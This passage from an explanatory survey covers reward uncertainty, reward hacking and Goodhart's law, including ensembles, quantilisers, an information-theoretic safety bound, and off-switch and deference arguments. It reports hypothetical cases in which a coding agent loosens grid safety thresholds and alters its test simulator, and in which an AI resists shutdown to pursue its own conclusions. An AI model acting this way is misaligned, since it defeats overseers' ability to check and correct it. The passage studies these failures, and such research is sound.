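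A result by Ono and colleagues makes part of the objection precise. The squared sensitivity of an advantage to all the network's parameters is $\|z_j-\bar z\|^2$ plus a non-negative term from the earlier layers. For small parameter changes, looking only at the last layer can therefore overstate how robust the advantage's sign is, but cannot understate it.

The last layer was still a useful guide in experiments. The rank correlation between $\Delta_j$ and how often the sign stayed the same was 0.72 with noise added to the whole network and 0.67 with noise added to the input embeddings. However, these tests compare a network with slightly altered copies of itself, which are unlikely to have learned to check citations.

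One reply is to include the earlier layers in the posterior, as Yang and colleagues do with adapters. They cite earlier findings that ensembles of last layers helped only a little in best-of-n selection, while LoRA ensembles did about as well as ensembles of full models. Another reply is to treat the features as uncertain too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) takes this approach, and its model predicts preferences better than an earlier uncertainty-aware model on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Better predictions on ordinary answers are only indirect evidence that the model would flag an exploit.

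Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, look for unusual answers directly. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtract its prediction error from the reward. When choosing among 512 answers to school maths problems, this penalty raised the rate of correct choices from 71.5% to 81.1%. Predicting the reward model's own features worked much better than predicting those of a random network, which suggests that learned features contain information about which answers are suspicious.

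However, the penalty alone, with no reward, reached 80.3%. On harder reasoning tasks from outside its training data, it reached 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the penalised reward and 1.7% for the reward model. Much of the gain therefore came from choosing typical answers. The penalty would still miss an exploit that looks typical in the reward model's features.

The best argument for ensembles is that separately trained networks might learn different features, but ensemble members often share training data and a starting network. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors are unbiased, training against a growing ensemble approaches the best achievable true reward. If the members share a bias, training approaches the best policy for the biased reward instead. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained against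 several evaluators improved at first, then learned patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy on maths problems fell.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that disagreement among judges cannot reveal an error they all share. Judge $j$'s score is $q + e_j$, the true quality plus that judge's error. Adding any amount to $q$ and subtracting it from every $e_j$ leaves all the scores unchanged, so no calculation on the scores alone can separate shared error from quality. In one of their tests, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors that the four share.

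Averaging still helped. With five judges and 32 answers to maths problems, using the average to choose gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge, and overestimated the quality of the chosen answers less. No other way of combining the scores, including a penalty for disagreement, was significantly better than the plain average. The language model solved only 3% of the problems, so this was a narrow test.

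Measuring a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as an answer key. Afrin and Shihab derive a bound on the remaining error from two outside measures of quality whose errors are unrelated. With 80 pairs of answers, the bound was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

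## Judging how far uncertainty protects against strong optimisation

An agent optimises strongly when it compares a huge number of options, including strange ones, and takes the one with the highest score. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For a proxy reward, this means that the top-scoring option is often one whose score overstates its true reward. Researchers disagree about whether an agent that is uncertain about the true reward can avoid this.

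### Two ways to be disappointed

In *regressional* Goodhart, the agent selects options partly for their true value and partly for lucky errors in the proxy. Suppose each option has a true value $V$ drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy score is $U = V + E$, where $E$ is an independent error with the same distribution. The best-scoring of 100 options has an average score of 3.5 but an average true value of only 1.8. Bayes' rule corrects this overestimate, because the expected true value of an option with score $u$ is $u/2$.

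Halving every score doesn't change which option ranks first. The correction matters more when some scores are less reliable than others. A score of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 implies an expected value of 2.4, while a score of 5 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 implies an expected value of 1.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy tracks the true reward over the usual range of scores but not at the extremes. Suppose now that one option in 100 belongs to an odd kind whose error has a standard deviation of 10. If $p(u)$ is the probability that an option with score $u$ is ordinary, then

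$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = p(u)\,\frac{u}{2} + \big(1-p(u)\big)\,\frac{u}{101}.$$

| Proxy score | Probability that the option is ordinary | Expected true value | What an agent expects if it has never heard of odd options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 93% | 1.87 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 61% | 1.53 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.01% | 0.08 | 4.0 |

An agent that knows about the odd options prefers a score of 4 to a score of 8, and it gets a true value of about 1.9 when choosing among 10,000 options. An agent that doesn't know about them always takes the highest score. Its average true value is 1.0 with 10 options and 1.3 with 100, but falls to 0.25 with 10,000 because a large search finds the 1% of options that its model gets wrong.

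### Armstrong's case for the right uncertainty

Armstrong (2019) argues in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* that designers should give an agent their best guess at the true reward and an honest account of how wrong that guess may be. If they do this well, Armstrong claims, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all."

In the example, a robot loses 1 point for each turn before it reaches a flag. With only this reward, it runs over a baby on the way. The designers add a penalty of 100 for running over babies, and the robot swerves and crushes some vases, which they also valued. Each added penalty rules out one bad route but not the next. Armstrong wants the robot to treat the baby as an example of the things it shouldn't crush. From some labelled examples, it learns that people value about one object in six, at 10 points each. Its best route then takes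 9 turns and crosses two unknown objects, for an expected total of −12.3.

People also tend to underestimate how many things they will turn out to care about. Suppose they first tell the robot that they value one object in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six, but in hindsight they value one in three. The robot can notice that the estimates keep rising and go straight to one in three. This raises the expected penalty for an unknown object from 1.7 points to 3.3, so a two-turn detour to avoid it becomes worthwhile.

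The robot in this example maximises its average reward. It is careful because it has learned that unknown objects have negative value on average. Alice's robot had no such prior mean for lava. The robot in this example was also estimating the right quantity, the share of objects that people value. In the comments on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai asked what would happen if the designers assigned some harmful kind of computation a value of exactly zero, with no uncertainty. Armstrong replied that the last part of the proposal, on unknown unknowns, was aspirational and underdeveloped.

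### What the distribution has to get right

Armstrong's argument requires more than a wide distribution over rewards. The agent should also average over the candidate rewards instead of adopting the most probable one, and the average can still be wrong in several ways.

The ideal reward may have too little probability. A prior that favours simple rewards makes this likely, because what people want is probably complicated.

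The ideal reward may also be hard to optimise. Suppose it has a 99% probability and the agent can earn at most 10 points under it, while a silly candidate with a 1% probability offers 1,000 points for something easy. Pursuing the silly candidate has an expected value of 10, compared with 9.9 for pursuing the ideal reward. Rescaling every candidate so that its best achievable total is 1 fixes this, though no method of rescaling is perfect.

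Finally, the candidate rewards may leave out diminishing returns. Suppose a household robot has ten hours to divide between cooking and cleaning, with a 60% chance that only cooking matters and a 40% chance that only cleaning does. If value is proportional to hours, the robot spends all ten on cooking. If value grows with the square root of hours, the robot spends about 6.9 hours cooking and 3.1 cleaning. People often fear that an optimiser will sacrifice one good thing entirely for another, partly because they believe in diminishing returns that the designers never wrote down.

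When these conditions are met, behaviour that looks like Goodhart's law can be correct. Suppose the true reward is for time spent in one of two rooms, with a 50.1% probability that it is the left room and a 49.9% probability that it is the right, and the robot can never find out which. It goes left and stays there. Moving between the rooms would waste time in the corridor, even though it might seem fairer. Someone who wanted the robot on the right would have approved of the rule of staying in the more probable room, if asked before knowing which room that would be.

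### Why a mixture can still fail

The main reply to Armstrong starts from the fact that maximising the average of the candidate rewards is the same as maximising one fixed reward, the posterior mean. If slightly wrong rewards are dangerous to optimise, a weighted average of them is also slightly wrong, and showing that it is safe to optimise requires a separate argument.

Including the true reward among the candidates doesn't guarantee a good plan. Suppose the true reward has a probability of 0.3, two rivals have 0.35 each, and all three range from 0 to 10. An ordinary plan scores 6 under each of them. A strange plan scores 0 under the true reward and 10 under both rivals, so its expected score is 7 and the optimiser chooses it. In the worst case, the true reward is guaranteed to influence the result only if its probability is above one half. The candidates usually give ordinary plans similar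 scores because they all fit the same evidence, but their scores for strange plans differ. A larger search is more likely to find a plan that scores high under most candidates and low under the true reward.

One answer is that the agent should ask a question before acting when it finds such disagreement. This helps as long as asking takes little effort and somebody can answer. But eventually the remaining candidate rewards may differ only in ways that no available evidence can settle, and the agent then maximises a mixture of them.

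Another answer is to multiply the candidates' scores together, each raised to the power of that candidate's probability. The ordinary plan then gets 6 and the strange one gets 0, because a plan that scores zero under any candidate scores zero overall. But this method requires a meaningful zero for every reward, and one absurd candidate that gives every useful plan a zero would leave the agent with no reason to choose any of them.

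Bayesian guarantees usually assume that one of the hypotheses is correct. *Calibration* is a weaker requirement: options that the agent expects to be worth about 4 must really average about 4. The naive agent in the earlier table is badly calibrated, because options with a score of 8 are really worth 0.08 on average. If it could see how its choices turned out, it would learn to mark such scores down. This would correct regressional errors, which recur often enough for the agent to learn from them. It would protect much less against extreme options, where the first mistake may do serious harm before the agent can learn from it.

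### Soft optimisation and missing probabilities

If the agent has the right posterior, maximising expected reward gives the best average result, so weaker optimisation can't improve on it. If the posterior is wrong, the expected reward is itself a proxy, and the agent is maximising that. Adding a distribution over possible posteriors doesn't solve the problem, because that distribution can also be wrong, so some proposals limit the agent's search instead.

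A *quantiliser* draws at random from the top fraction $q$ of some base distribution of actions, ranked by the proxy. With the odd options from before, and an agent that doesn't know about them, the results are:

| Fraction sampled from | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All options | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1.20 |
| Top 5% | 1.37 |
| Top 1% | 1.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.17 |

The quantiliser makes any action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The expected harm from any source can therefore grow by at most the same factor, even if the agent doesn't know about that source. With $q$ at 5%, the agent gets less than the 1.9 it would get with a correct posterior, but far more than the 0.25 from naive maximisation. The base distribution has to consist of fairly harmless actions, and the designer has to choose $q$ without seeing the right-hand column.

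Another proposal separates ordinary risk from *Knightian* uncertainty, where there are no definite probabilities. An ideal Bayesian wouldn't need this distinction, but a real agent's probabilities are approximate, and choosing the best-looking of many options favours those it has overrated. If 40 equally good options have independent Gaussian errors of the same size, the best-looking one is overrated by 2.2 standard deviations on average. With 200,000 options, the figure is about 4.5. An agent that tracks how uncertain its own probabilities are can subtract more from the less reliable estimates, and more still when it searches over more options.

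Suppose Alice's robot knows only that the probability of lava being worth −10 is between 10% and 60%, and that lava is otherwise worth 0. The earlier route across one lava cell then has an average reward between −10 and −5, and the detour is worth −7. A robot that judges each route by its lowest average takes the detour. This rule is less pessimistic than planning for the worst candidate reward, which would score the lava route at −14. But the robot still needs the right limits on the probability, and an upper limit of 60% can be as wrong as a single probability estimate.

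### How much a safe proxy has to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* approaches the question through information. It considers an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. This reward depends only on the *outcome*, such as the whole history of what the agent observes, not on how the agent brought it about.

The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward penalises power cuts and checks that the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. An agent taking random actions would be useless, but it would probably do little damage because it would be unlikely to get even one change accepted.

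Under the theorem's conditions, a proxy $\hat r$ that is safe for such an agent must satisfy

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\Big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\text{Bern}\big(\bar V+\tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\big)\Big).$$

- $I(r^*;\hat r)$ is the *mutual information* between the true reward and the proxy, or how many bits the proxy carries about what the designer wants. A designer who sends a message of fixed length needs at least this many bits.
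- $\bar V$ is the best average true reward that the agent can earn by fully optimising a reward function chosen without any information, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that result. The $\bar\sigma/2$ allows for negative rewards.
- $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold. It lies between $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$, the best average that a policy chosen without any information can earn. The proxy counts as safe if the agent's average true reward is at least $V^\dagger$.
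- $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the *expected attainability* of outcome $o$. In each possible environment, take the highest probability with which any policy could bring about $o$, then average over environments. The supremum picks out the most attainable outcome.
- $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how different two distributions are. $\text{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and for two coins

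$$d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(p)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(q)\big)=p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution, and that whether an outcome is attainable doesn't depend on how good it is.

#### The toy case

The paper's toy case shows where the two factors come from. In it, safe outcomes have a reward of 1 and unsafe outcomes have a reward of 0. To use invented numbers, suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, one outcome in a million is attainable, and 90% of policies lead to safe outcomes. On average, a randomly chosen policy then earns 0.9, while perfect optimisation of a random reward function earns 0.01.

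Give each outcome a random label from 1 to a million, and let only the outcomes with one particular label be attainable. The agent will find out which label it is, but the designer has to write the proxy first. The agent then takes the highest-rated outcome with that label, so a safe proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in a large share of the million groups. Raising the chance of a safe choice from 1% to 50% in one group takes at least

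$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.33 \text{ bits}.$$

Information about one group says nothing about another, because the rewards are independent. The total is therefore at least 2.33 million bits.

That is only about 0.3 megabytes, but an answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit, so the designer would have to give at least 2.33 million answers, more than eight times as many as the largest set of comparisons in the *RewardUQ* tests. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* expects the real requirement to be far larger. It supposes that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes.

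The terabyte figure looks too high as a general estimate. The divergence depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description of one would be, and most details in a terabyte of logs may be irrelevant to safety. A proxy can also draw on sources other than answers to questions. For example, a language model's training text contains a lot of information about what people want, which counts towards the total if it shapes the proxy.

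#### The assumption of independent rewards

Independence means that the agent learns nothing about one outcome's reward from another's, which is clearly false of real preferences. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into known cells, where outcomes in the same cell have the same reward and different cells have independent rewards. The bound has the same form, but uses the attainability of a cell instead of that of an outcome.

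The paper argues that this may not help much. If similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments, and each policy leads to one definite outcome, then a cell is no more attainable than its members. The argument fails if some broad and recognisable kind of safe outcome, such as the grid continuing to run as it does now, is attainable in almost every environment. The attainability factor would then be close to 1, and the bound in the example would drop from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits. The theorem is therefore most worrying for agents whose good outcomes are hard to describe in advance and vary greatly between environments.

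#### Whether a posterior escapes the bound

The theorem covers any reward function on outcomes, so it still applies when an IRD agent maximises the posterior mean instead of the proxy it receives. The proof in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* itself replaces the proxy with this mean, $\mathbb{E}[r^*\mid\hat r]$, the average true reward given the proxy, and shows that the replacement never lowers the expected true reward. But the mean is calculated from the proxy and so contains no extra information. Averaging makes the best use of the proxy, but it can't compensate for a proxy that contains too little information about the true reward.

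The paper doesn't discuss worst-case planning, but a similar argument applies. Suppose the agent draws some candidate reward functions from its posterior and scores each outcome by the lowest reward any of them assigns it. This score is itself a fixed reward function computed from the designer's evidence, so the theorem applies directly. If the agent instead takes the worst case over a whole plan, it has no fixed reward for each outcome, but it still chooses using only the evidence and the outcomes that each plan could produce. Under the theorem's assumptions and a correct prior, no such rule has a higher expected true reward than maximising the posterior mean. So if a pessimistic rule reached the safety threshold, maximising the posterior mean would too, and the evidence would have to contain the required bits.

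The toy case shows why pessimism fails here. If the designer has confirmed 1,000 outcomes as safe, there is only about a 0.1% chance that the agent can attain any of them. When it can attain none, every attainable outcome looks equally bad in the worst case, but the agent must still pick one. Its choice is then safe about 1% of the time.

Suppose the agent instead fell back on a randomly chosen policy whenever it recognised no safe outcome. It would fall back about 99.9% of the time, and its outcome would be safe about 90% of the time. The theorem doesn't cover this agent, because the agent usually chooses a policy without regard to the outcome. Much of the protection in risk-averse planning may come from a familiar default like this rather than from the pessimistic scores.

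### Limited optimisation and continued learning

The first remedy in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is to limit the optimisation. Start from $P_0$, a uniform distribution over the best policies that an agent could choose without any information, and select the distribution over policies $P$ that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r]-d_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

$\lambda$ sets the optimisation pressure. At zero the agent keeps to $P_0$, and as $\lambda$ grows it moves towards the policies in $P_0$ that score highest on the proxy. The paper proves that if the policies in $P_0$ sometimes differ in true value, then however few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some $\lambda$ above zero give a better average result than $V_0$. The proof uses a proxy equal to the scaled-down true reward plus independent noise. With this proxy, raising $\lambda$ slightly above zero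 increases the true reward at a rate proportional to the variance in true value among the policies in $P_0$.

The paper calls this *Goldilocks' law*, and the quantiliser table shows the same pattern, with the best results in the middle. Ways to limit optimisation include penalising departures from a reference policy, as in the ORPO method of Laidlaw and co-authors, and stopping training early. The theorem doesn't give a way to find a good $\lambda$ without measuring the true reward. Limiting the agent also gives up some of what a more capable one could achieve.

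The second remedy is to keep learning about the reward after deployment. The designer can react to what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may pick up evidence from its surroundings. The toy case suggests how much this could help, although the paper doesn't make the calculation. The million groups matter only because the designer has to give information about the reward before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. An agent that knows which outcomes are attainable can describe them one at a time and ask whether each is safe. If 1% of them are safe, it needs 100 questions on average to find a safe one. This requires a designer who can judge an outcome from its description, and an agent that still accepts the answers.

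### When the agent has finished updating

The *off-switch game* is a simple model of why an uncertain agent would accept correction. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that may book an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant's estimate of the booking's value to the user is uniform between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If it proposes the booking and lets the user refuse, the user has a 60% chance of approving, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 18.

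The advantage of deferring shrinks as the assistant learns. With a range from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and deferring 40.5. In general, for a range from $-a$ to $b$, deferring gains $a^2/(2(a+b))$, which falls to zero when the assistant is sure that the booking isn't harmful. Neth points out that the assistant may mishear the answer, and this can cancel a small advantage. If the assistant mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, with probability $\epsilon$, deferring with the range above is worth $40.5-41\epsilon$. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking.

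Neth also shows that the result depends on how the agent makes decisions. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that use imprecise probabilities, can prefer not to receive free information because it might mislead them. This complicates proposals that rely on caution or Knightian uncertainty, since the features that make an agent careful could also make it less willing to ask for information.

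Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an AI may still resist being switched off when it is uncertain about its reward. Suppose an AI thinks that one of two rewards is correct and that people know which. With invented numbers, the best compromise between the two is worth 5 to the AI, and people left to themselves would achieve 7. If those were the only options, the AI would let people switch it off. But it could also resist, study people until it knew which reward was correct, and then achieve 10. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist from the start. If it can never resolve its uncertainty, it ends up maximising a fixed average of the two rewards, and again has nothing to gain by deferring.

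Resistance is harmful if the AI's final conclusion is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It might consult people carefully about colours, but no answer would make it give up paperclips.

Defenders of reward uncertainty can reply that the problem is the prior. If the true reward is among the candidates and the AI interprets the evidence correctly, it will resist being switched off only when that really would be worse for people, just as a parent doesn't obey every wish of an angry toddler. An AI with a long future would also have good reason to keep learning for a long time before doing anything drastic. This reply seems right when those conditions hold, but people want an off switch mainly in case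 the designers got the prior or the evidence model wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Carey that an agent with a wrong prior over people's values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent such resistance.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying a shutdown request and evading it, because the request itself expresses what people want. This applies even if the agent thinks it could do more good by carrying on. The paper accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but argues that this is still far from causing a catastrophe after emphatic warnings. The weight an agent gives to such requests offers some protection if its prior is slightly wrong, but none if the prior gives them no weight.

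Other researchers build in the acceptance of correction separately, so that it doesn't depend on the agent being uncertain:

- *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies any given goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. The off-switch result requires an agent that is already trying to satisfy human preferences, which is itself an unsolved problem.
- Thornley, whose proposal *The Veto Variable* describes, would give agents incomplete preferences, with no preference between longer and shorter trajectories. This requires no uncertainty about the objective.
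- *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) learns safety and task performance as separate rewards instead of adding them into one number. It proves that if the learning and planning errors are small, the probability of violating a safety condition stays within a bound.

An agent built in one of these ways could still use IRD to decide how to drive across Alice's map. Its designers would have to get its response to a stop command right, but that is far less to specify than everything Alice wants.
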